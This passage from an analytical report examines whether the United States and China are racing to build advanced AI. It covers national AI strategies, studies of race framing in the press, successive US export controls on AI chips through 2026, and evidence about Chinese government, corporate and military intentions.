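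It is less clear what the winner would gain. The White House wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. On that view, winning means getting the world to use American chips, models and applications. The introduction never mentions AGI, which was the whole purpose of the race the Commission proposed. This difference affects the choice between racing and restraint because a country can win back lost market share, so losing this kind of race would be less final than letting a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. Words such as "dominance" and "victory" nevertheless suggest that second place is worth little.

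The plan also recommends actions that would be better evidence of racing than its title. Officials were to enforce export controls on compute more strictly, collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, compare how quickly the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States and its rivals were adopting AI, and remove federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI development. Other recommendations concern safety, including research on how models work, tests of their risks and protection against biological threats. All of these are instructions or proposals, and Congress would have to approve any new funding.

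On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported that month. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the administration saw advanced AI at least partly as a security matter. The name and leadership do not show whether the task force was meant to speed up AI, manage its dangers or both.

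### What other countries want

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in February 2019, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 were writing one. The two researchers searched for strategies from 205 countries and then read 74 that were public and in English. For each strategy, they recorded which goals, methods and principles it contained:

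| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Build national capacity | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Four in five strategies aim at leadership, but only one in five gives national security as a goal. A country can aim to lead without trying to beat a great power. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. Governments mostly planned to lead through research, innovation and skills, which they would also want if they cared only about growth.

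Governments are probably more concerned with national security than the figure suggests. Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies for a single sector, including defence, and strategies that had no English version. They note that governments may deal with military AI in other documents, as Canada did in its Defence Industrial Strategy of 2026. Even so, the spread of national plans is poor evidence of a worldwide race. Many governments may have copied a fashionable kind of document, which would also explain why nearly all the plans include commitments to research and ethics.

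European strategies aim for both growth and less dependence on others. Italy's 2024 strategy emphasises industrial competitiveness, Sweden's links AI to the resilience of society, and Ireland's echoes the European Commission's ambition to lead the world. EU members mention national security and human rights as goals more often than the Commission does. European politicians also talk about "strategic autonomy" and "digital sovereignty", meaning having enough technology of their own to make independent choices.

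The United Arab Emirates wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031. Saudi Arabia announced in 2020 that it wanted to rank among the top 15 countries by 2030, a goal that many countries can achieve at the same time. India's 2018 strategy had the slogan "AI for All" and concentrated on fields such as health, farming and education.

India also has reasons to avoid choosing a side. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, groups it with South Korea and Singapore as "technological swing states", which have technical ability and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. Such countries can delay commitments, cooperate with each power on different matters, or help to reconcile competing rules. Tran argues that uncertainty about AI makes this attractive, because a government that commits early may choose the wrong technology or lose access to the other side's market. On this account, the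 US–China rivalry shapes these countries' policies without making them competitors in the same race.

In *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that only the United States and China could realistically control every layer of AI technology, from chips and energy to data and finished models, and that other states can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. He thinks many of these states waste effort trying to build the most advanced models when they could get good enough AI from others. The 59 strategies that aim at leadership give some support to that worry, though "leadership" in those strategies may not mean what Späth means by it.

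Späth believes that the United States and China are in a real race in which the winner gains global power. He also observes that open models, which anyone can download, tend to catch up with the best models within months. These views are in some tension, because if open models help the country that is behind to catch up, a lead in AI may not last long enough to be decisive.

According to Faveri and Bhasin, most major economies had updated their national AI strategies by 2025 or were doing so, and the new versions give more weight than the first ones to compute, safety and control over national data. Governments that fear losing access to chips or models have a reason to build their own, even if they have no wish to outdo other countries. The race framing may therefore matter to third countries mainly because they expect the United States and China to act on it.

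### How common was race language in the press?

Official documents are few, so researchers have also measured race language in news articles. In 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noticed a surge in Google results for "AI arms race". Writers may have become keener on the phrase, or they may only have been writing much more about AI. To tell which, one needs to know what share of all AI coverage used such language.

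*Mainframes*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated this share by searching more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the magazine Foreign Affairs and the defence website Defense One. It looked for a "competition frame", defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more parties, including companies. The number of articles with this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan.

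The researchers also recorded why people used the frame. Most used it to explain events, some to criticise the idea of a race, and others to argue for a change. In the United States, the people most often associated with arguing for a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments stood out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critic who says that the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West. Russia's prominence suggests this is slightly too sweeping. China's absence from the top of the list fits the claim, but English-language articles are a poor source for what Chinese officials tell a Chinese audience.

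*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the same centre, searched a much larger sample of 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. An automated search counted the competition frame whenever a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It found 1,702 cases, 728 of them from 2020. That year the frame appeared in 1.3% of AI articles, about as often as the killer robots, mass unemployment and economic gold rush frames combined. As in the smaller sample, the competition frame's share peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out.

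Race language was the most common of the four dramatic frames, but it was still rare. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the frames, and many were ordinary financial news. The count also includes a good deal of business competition. Its largest single source, with 380 cases, was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. But the search only matched words that appear close together, so it will miss articles that describe a race at greater length.

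Imbrie and colleagues found that specialist foreign policy outlets began describing AI in more varied ways after 2015, while outlets for a wider public converged on competition. They suggested that the specialists' earlier alarm might have encouraged the public's later view. The order of events fits that explanation, but they did not trace how the idea spread, and journalists could have picked it up directly from politicians and companies.

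Neither count goes beyond 2020. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, published in Big Data & Society, describes a noticeable escalation in "arms race" rhetoric between 2017 and 2023. She collected articles in 2022 and 2023 using daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", then analysed the language of the relevant ones. This method suits her main question, how American media portray China, but it cannot show how common the rhetoric was because the alerts returned only articles that matched her search phrases.

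McInerney argues that much of this coverage presents the race as a clash between two incompatible civilisations and revives older American fears of Asian technology, such as the alarm over Japanese cars in the 1980s. She links that attitude to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022. People who believe two civilisations are bound to clash will doubt that the other side would ever hold back, and in a stag hunt such doubt can start a race.

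## How have US limits on chip exports to China developed?

American officials had been trying to hold back China's AI industry for almost three years when the White House first put "Winning the Race" on the cover of a plan in July 2025. Their main tool was export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a government licence for it.

### Why chips are a point of control

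Governments can restrict exports of chips more easily than exports of data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for AI. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. TSMC's most advanced production requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

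Only one of these companies is American, so the US government relies on foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, some goods made abroad need an American licence if they are the direct product of American technology or software. Chip factories around the world depend on American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can fall under US law even if it never enters the United States.

### The rule of October 2022

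On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the rule on which the later ones build. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a restricted chip by its performance, whoever the buyer was. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- **Links to other chips.** It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, counting both directions. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so slow links waste much of the chips' power.
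- **Processing power.** It scored at least 4,800 when one multiplied its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can usually do more operations if each one uses fewer bits, and the multiplication makes the two kinds of work comparable.

Nvidia's A100, a chip that many AI developers were using at the time, shows how the test works. The figures come from the datasheet that Nvidia published for it:

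| | Threshold | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to other chips | 600 gigabytes a second | 600 gigabytes a second |
| Score for 8-bit operations | 4,800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 |
| Score for 16-bit operations | 4,800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 |

The A100 met the first threshold exactly and exceeded the second by 4%, which suggests that officials set the thresholds with this chip in mind. Nvidia also advertised speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but the Bureau did not count those.

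Officials were to refuse most licence applications. The Bureau also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not make its own replacements for the chips it could no longer buy. Americans needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make the most advanced chips, whether or not they knew what the chips were for. Officials judged applications on their merits if the factory in China belonged to an American or allied company.

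The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which goods were for military use. This is Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence, and the Bureau dealt with it by restricting powerful chips for everyone in China, including companies that wanted them only for civilian uses such as recommending videos.

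The Bureau also cited China's ambitions as a reason, noting that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030", a goal from the State Council's 2017 plan. The Council had justified that plan by citing other countries' strategies. Each government had therefore justified its own measures by citing the plans of the other, or of a group of countries that included the other. But the Bureau mentioned China's goal in only one clause of a long passage about weapons and surveillance, and it did not mention AGI among its reasons.

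Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that controls on Russia had shown that such measures could impose costs on adversaries and wear down their forces over time.

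Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as American chips improve, so a rival gets better chips every few years but never the newest ones. If the threshold stays at 4,800, the gap between the chips available to American and Chinese buyers widens with each new generation. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead also sets no point at which the lead would be large enough. Chinese officials could have seen a rule against chips for weapons laboratories as defensive, but they had much less reason to see this goal as defensive.

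### Closing the gaps

Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the rule. The A800 had the A100's processing power but could exchange only 400 gigabytes a second with other chips, so it met only one of the rule's two conditions and needed no licence. The H800 was a similarly limited version of the newer and much faster H100.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the Bureau's controls to Macau in January. That October, the Bureau issued another rule to address Nvidia's new chips. It dropped the condition about links between chips. A chip now needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and packed that performance into a small enough area. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials added the density measure to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining many smaller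 ones, and expected the new test to cover the A800 and H800.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists further changes. Exporters had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the limit, while chips for consumer products got an exemption. The Bureau also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to another country.

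In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more chipmaking equipment, along with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly enough to avoid leaving them idle. In January 2025 the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted unless they had good evidence otherwise. This made it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company.

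That same month, in its last days, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Officials wanted to expand controls that had begun with China and influence where large data centres were built around the world. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists 18 places besides the United States with easier access, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies elsewhere could qualify for larger quantities by meeting security conditions.

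The diffusion rule also contained the first US control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without repeating the training. The October 2022 rule covered chips, chipmaking equipment, and the software and technology for them, but not trained models, although some accounts date the control on weights to that year. Officials were also worried about rented computing power. In the Bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, they warned cloud companies that if they helped most foreign customers train a powerful enough model, its weights might leave the country without a licence.

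### Changes of course under Trump

The diffusion rule never took practical effect, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and American allies. The rule would have made many countries outside the favoured group ask permission to build data centres, even though they had no wish to compete with the United States.

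The administration changed its mind more quickly about the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule. The H20's score is about 2,400, half the threshold, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government required a licence for the H20, and that it expected this to cause losses of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The payment does not make the chip less useful to an army, so the arrangement is hard to explain by the security reasons of 2022 alone.

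According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Trump then went further, announcing after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip that can train advanced models as well as run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the government eased its licensing policy in January 2026. He thought the controls harmed the United States itself, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country".

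In the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presumed that they would refuse such sales and promised to consider each application. The new policy covered chips that scored below 21,000, more than four times the threshold of 2022, and whose memory could move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters also had to show that:

- sales to China would not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers needed;
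- shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States.

Chips going from Taiwan to China had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government charged a 25% tariff when they arrived there.

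The Bureau justified this by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", an aim close to Sullivan's. But the policy looks like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, since China could buy the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips. Both policies are compatible with wanting to win, depending on what winning means. If it means gaining AGI and a decisive strategic advantage, every chip sold to China helps a rival get there. If it means having "the largest AI ecosystem", as the White House wrote in 2025, refusing to sell gives up part of the market.

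Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned that month, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200, and Washington had released a new rule days before the announcement, but Nvidia did not attribute the halt to either.

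### Rented chips

A company can use chips without owning them by renting time on them in another country and sending its data over the internet. The rules of 2022 and 2023 governed where chips went and who received them, so a Chinese company could lawfully train a model on Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia.

Another route, buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, was less clearly legal. After the government dropped the diffusion rule, some companies apparently believed that Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad could buy chips freely. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, says the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used this route to obtain processors as advanced as Blackwell without the required licences. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau responded with guidance that the 2023 licence requirement had remained in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement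 Pause Has Limits* explains. Under the rules at that time, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, where US officials would still refuse by default.

The House of Representatives voted to go further, passing a bill against remote access to chips by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on the blog of the data centre company Introl. The government acted on its own authority with the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

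According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for a significant volume is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 2,400 A100s at 4,992 each. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed many American engineers in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Each H800 scores about 15,800, for a total of about 32 million, more than twice the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the Bureau adds their scores together.

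Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so the Bureau no longer treats every commercial use as a possible military one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies can still supply their own data centres there if the exporter reports the shipments.

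With the same rule, the Bureau formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It said the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", so the US has never enforced an export control on model weights themselves. The administration had rejected a worldwide system in 2025 and was now building a smaller one, with a list of suspect destinations instead of tiers.

According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The announcement does not explain why it happened, though it suggests that the agencies disagreed about how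 strict to be.

### The bills before Congress

Presidents can loosen most of these rules as easily as they tighten them, and some members of Congress want to take away that freedom. In July 2026 they moved to attach three export control measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

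The main measure is the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Blackwell for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three bills to the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, notes that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for them, and his was the last approval their sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by 5 December.

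Many Republicans supported limits that their own president had been relaxing, so pressure to restrict China's compute came from several parts of the American government. But the H20 and H200 decisions show how far one president and one company could loosen the policy, at least for a while.

### Have the controls worked?

The United States has far more compute than China. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China had 15%. They estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose restricted chips. American companies have also spent much more on data centres, so some of the gap would exist without export controls.

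The H200 sales are indirect evidence of a chip shortage in China. Chinese companies spent $2.4 billion in a quarter on these older-generation chips even though their government wanted them to buy Chinese ones. They probably would not have done so if domestic chips had been as good and as plentiful. Reuters also reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That is a small number for companies with hundreds of millions of users, but it is about five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. A shortage can therefore prevent a company from serving all its customers without preventing it from training one strong model.

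The delay in closing the gaps also let DeepSeek train its V3 model on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until the October 2023 rule came into force. V3 is therefore weak evidence that chip controls do not work. It better supports the view that engineers can do a great deal with modest amounts of compute, and a shortage gives them a strong reason to learn how.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling at the low end of that range would hardly matter, but at the high end it would defeat much of the purpose of the controls and mean that official sales figures badly understate how much compute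 Chinese developers have.

Rented chips may matter more, because a company can use them openly and at any scale. According to unnamed sources in a November 2026 article in The Business Times, "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development", the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The forecast is unusually specific, though it comes from people with an interest in the outcome. If it is right, earlier controls left a large gap, and the new rule could considerably slow at least one leading Chinese developer.

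In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the controls can point out that China is still behind, and critics can point out that four years of restrictions have produced a lead of only months. The size of the lag alone cannot show how well the controls have worked, because it depends on much besides chips. Chinese developers can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation narrows the gap between models but not the gap in compute. The controls may therefore have had a larger effect on how many people and companies China can supply with AI than on the quality of its best model.

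### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls argue that delaying China by a few years is valuable if AI is about to become decisive, even if China eventually makes good chips. They also argue that China cannot quickly replace a supply chain that took several countries decades to build. On this view, the restrictions on chipmaking equipment matter as much as those on chips, because without them Nvidia's customers would buy from Chinese factories instead.

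Opponents reply that the ban does hand those customers to Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies have little reason to buy worse domestic chips when they can get the best American ones, but they have to if they expect Washington to cut off their supply. Their purchases then fund research into better domestic chips, while Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on its own research. Reversals make this worse, because a buyer who has seen the rules for the H20 change twice in four months will want another supplier even when sales are legal.

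However, China was already trying to become self-reliant in chips before the controls. The State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017, and China's semiconductor fund had been investing since 2014. The controls' main effect was probably on the behaviour of Chinese companies, which could ignore their government's hopes and buy from Nvidia as long as Nvidia could sell to them.

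Much of the disagreement over the controls is about how quickly AI will develop and spread. People who expect AGI within a few years will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, while those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy will not think the lead is worth that. Neither side can show when AGI will arrive, and both have to judge the controls before they know.

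Even if the controls give the leader more time, they make AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time to take precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large lead can take precautions and still win, but the teams cannot react to each other. A government that loses access to chips can react by spending more, taking greater risks to catch up, or concluding that its rival was never going to show restraint.

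## Is China racing, and how has it responded to the United States?

American officials cited China's ambitions when they began to restrict its access to chips in 2022, and many Americans have since assumed that those ambitions include building AGI first. Whether China has that goal is a separate question from whether it responds to American measures in kind, as expected in a security dilemma. A government with little interest in AGI may still retaliate when a rival cuts off its chips.

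### What the government says it wants

In August 2025 China's State Council set out its current AI policy in the AI+ Initiative, which calls for companies and public services to adopt AI quickly. Its targets are more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) calls the initiative China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into other industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

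In the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious because it commits the government to no particular approach. The Communist Party's Politburo had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a system with many applications rather than one that matches people at almost everything.

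China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On that view, a country gains more from using AI widely than from being the first to build the most advanced system.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who warned about race rhetoric in 2018, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made a similar case in a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether those leaders wanted AGI as Americans usually define it. Some prominent Chinese scientists, such as Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao,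 believe an AI needs a body that can act in the physical world before it can become truly general.

AI improved a lot in the year after that article, so some of those advisers may have changed their minds. A secret programme would also not appear in public documents. But as Katzke and Futerman pointed out, a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Neither Transformer nor The Wire China found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

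### Compute and money

Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather China's scarce chips in a few places, as a government that wanted to build AGI itself probably would. This is good evidence against a state-run project, but it is little evidence about whether Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, since American companies are trying to build it even though the US government has not taken over their chips.

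Chinese companies have also spent much less than American ones. Transformer compares the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI with the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu raised from investors and its stock market flotation. Zhipu is a small company, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Alibaba, which is far larger, said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still much less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres.

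Low spending could mean that Chinese companies do not want AGI as much, or that they cannot buy the chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, thinks that Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry have both pushed Chinese developers to compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that staking everything on ever more compute would make little sense for companies with fewer chips and less capital. The US controls have made Chinese intentions harder to judge, because nobody knows how much these companies would have spent without them.

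### Signs of greater ambition

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and cites a Bloomberg report that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. Chinese executives, like their American counterparts, have commercial reasons to talk this way, but a company can join a race without its government's encouragement.

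These companies are also close behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The think tank uses these figures to question whether the United States can keep its lead by denying China compute. It also doubts that AI has a finish line, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But a follower this close could take the lead if the leader stumbled. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close races are the most dangerous when everyone knows who is ahead.

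*The three main doctrines* mentions a government investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. The Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced the investment, so much of it is probably loans and other financing that companies will have to repay. The investment is evidence of a strong industrial policy, but a government that cared only about growth would also want one.

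Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes China as "mobilizing the power of the state to close the gap" with the United States, but says that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would mean. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". As a contrary sign, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

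### What Chinese military writers think

The clearest evidence that fear of the United States has influenced Chinese thinking concerns weapons. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined every article in China's largest academic database whose title contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". There were 140, dating from 1988 to 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The researchers read the articles and used software to count words and identify those that appeared next to "USA".

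Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, which appeared more often than all other countries combined. The writers measured China's progress against it and treated it as a model to copy. They mostly described China as behind and wanted it to catch up, whereas many American commentators at the time claimed China was winning or had already won. A few Chinese writers thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in practical military uses of AI.

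Interest was minimal until 2015 and then grew quickly. The study links this growth to two events. One came in late 2014, when the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset", a plan to preserve America's military advantage through new technology, including AI. Some Chinese writers saw it as an effort to strengthen deterrence and others as an effort to stay ahead of China and Russia, but they generally concluded that China had to rethink its own strategy. This is an example of a security dilemma, since even those who thought the American aim was defensive were not reassured.

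The other event came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London-based company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Although AlphaGo was built to play a board game, the most cited of the 140 articles, funded by an army research programme, analysed what it might mean for warfare. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, a co-author of the article, wrote elsewhere that an army that fell behind in machinery or computer networks could eventually catch up, but one that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war might start before it caught up.

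The writers had reasons besides fear to make these arguments. The study opens with a plea for China to "catch up" from an employee of a state-owned defence electronics company, which could expect to profit if the government agreed. Specialists in military AI are also likely to think it important. Two of the writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring confusion and make the army less effective, but the study found such caution rare.

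Word counts show what people paid attention to, but cannot prove that American plans caused Chinese ones. The study claims that China swiftly copied the White House's 2016 AI strategy in its own 2017 plan, but acknowledges in a footnote that various Chinese AI initiatives began earlier. The articles were also public and do not state the army's official position. The sample ends in 2022, the year of the first major chip controls, so it shows that Chinese strategists felt threatened before the controls, but not how the controls changed their views.

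### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh developed his argument further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published as a book chapter in 2026. The chapter addresses a strong version of the race story, in which the first country to build AGI gains a decisive and lasting strategic advantage. He thought it plausible that AI would one day make such a lead possible. But in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines*, he objected that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he saw only one. He argued that the Western story did not fit how China described or developed AI, and that the race to AGI that did exist was mainly between American companies.

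The evidence so far supports him on the Chinese government and AGI. The government's main AI policy is about adoption, it has not gathered chips for a national project, and the Five-Year Plan gives AGI only a cautious clause. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also concluded that no race to AGI was under way, although some people believed that one had started. However, only a few writers say this, and some of them have worked together. Much of the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author had been writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached the similar judgement mentioned earlier in a paper with Rendall.

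The argument fits Chinese companies less well, since several say they want AGI and they are only months behind. The argument also does not extend to military AI. In 2016, before most Americans were talking about an AI race with China, Hu published a warning that a country which falls behind may never catch up, which resembles American reasoning about decisive advantage. Both countries could fear falling behind while pursuing different goals, with the United States racing for AGI and China trying not to fall further behind in weapons and industry.

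Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that if one government expects superintelligence and the other expects better factory software, each may misjudge how much the other would risk to stop it. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed widely about how destructive the bombs were. Rendall and colleagues added that China might feel compelled to race if the American account became widely accepted, even if it is wrong today.

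### Minerals for chips

China cannot deny the United States advanced AI chips, because American companies do not buy them from China. It does refine most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices, and it dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which go into some kinds of chips. Its commerce ministry has used this position several times soon after an American measure:

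| American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: announces tariffs on most of the world | 4 April 2025: requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | 9 October 2025: extends its rare earth controls, with special scrutiny of sales for advanced chips and for AI with military uses |

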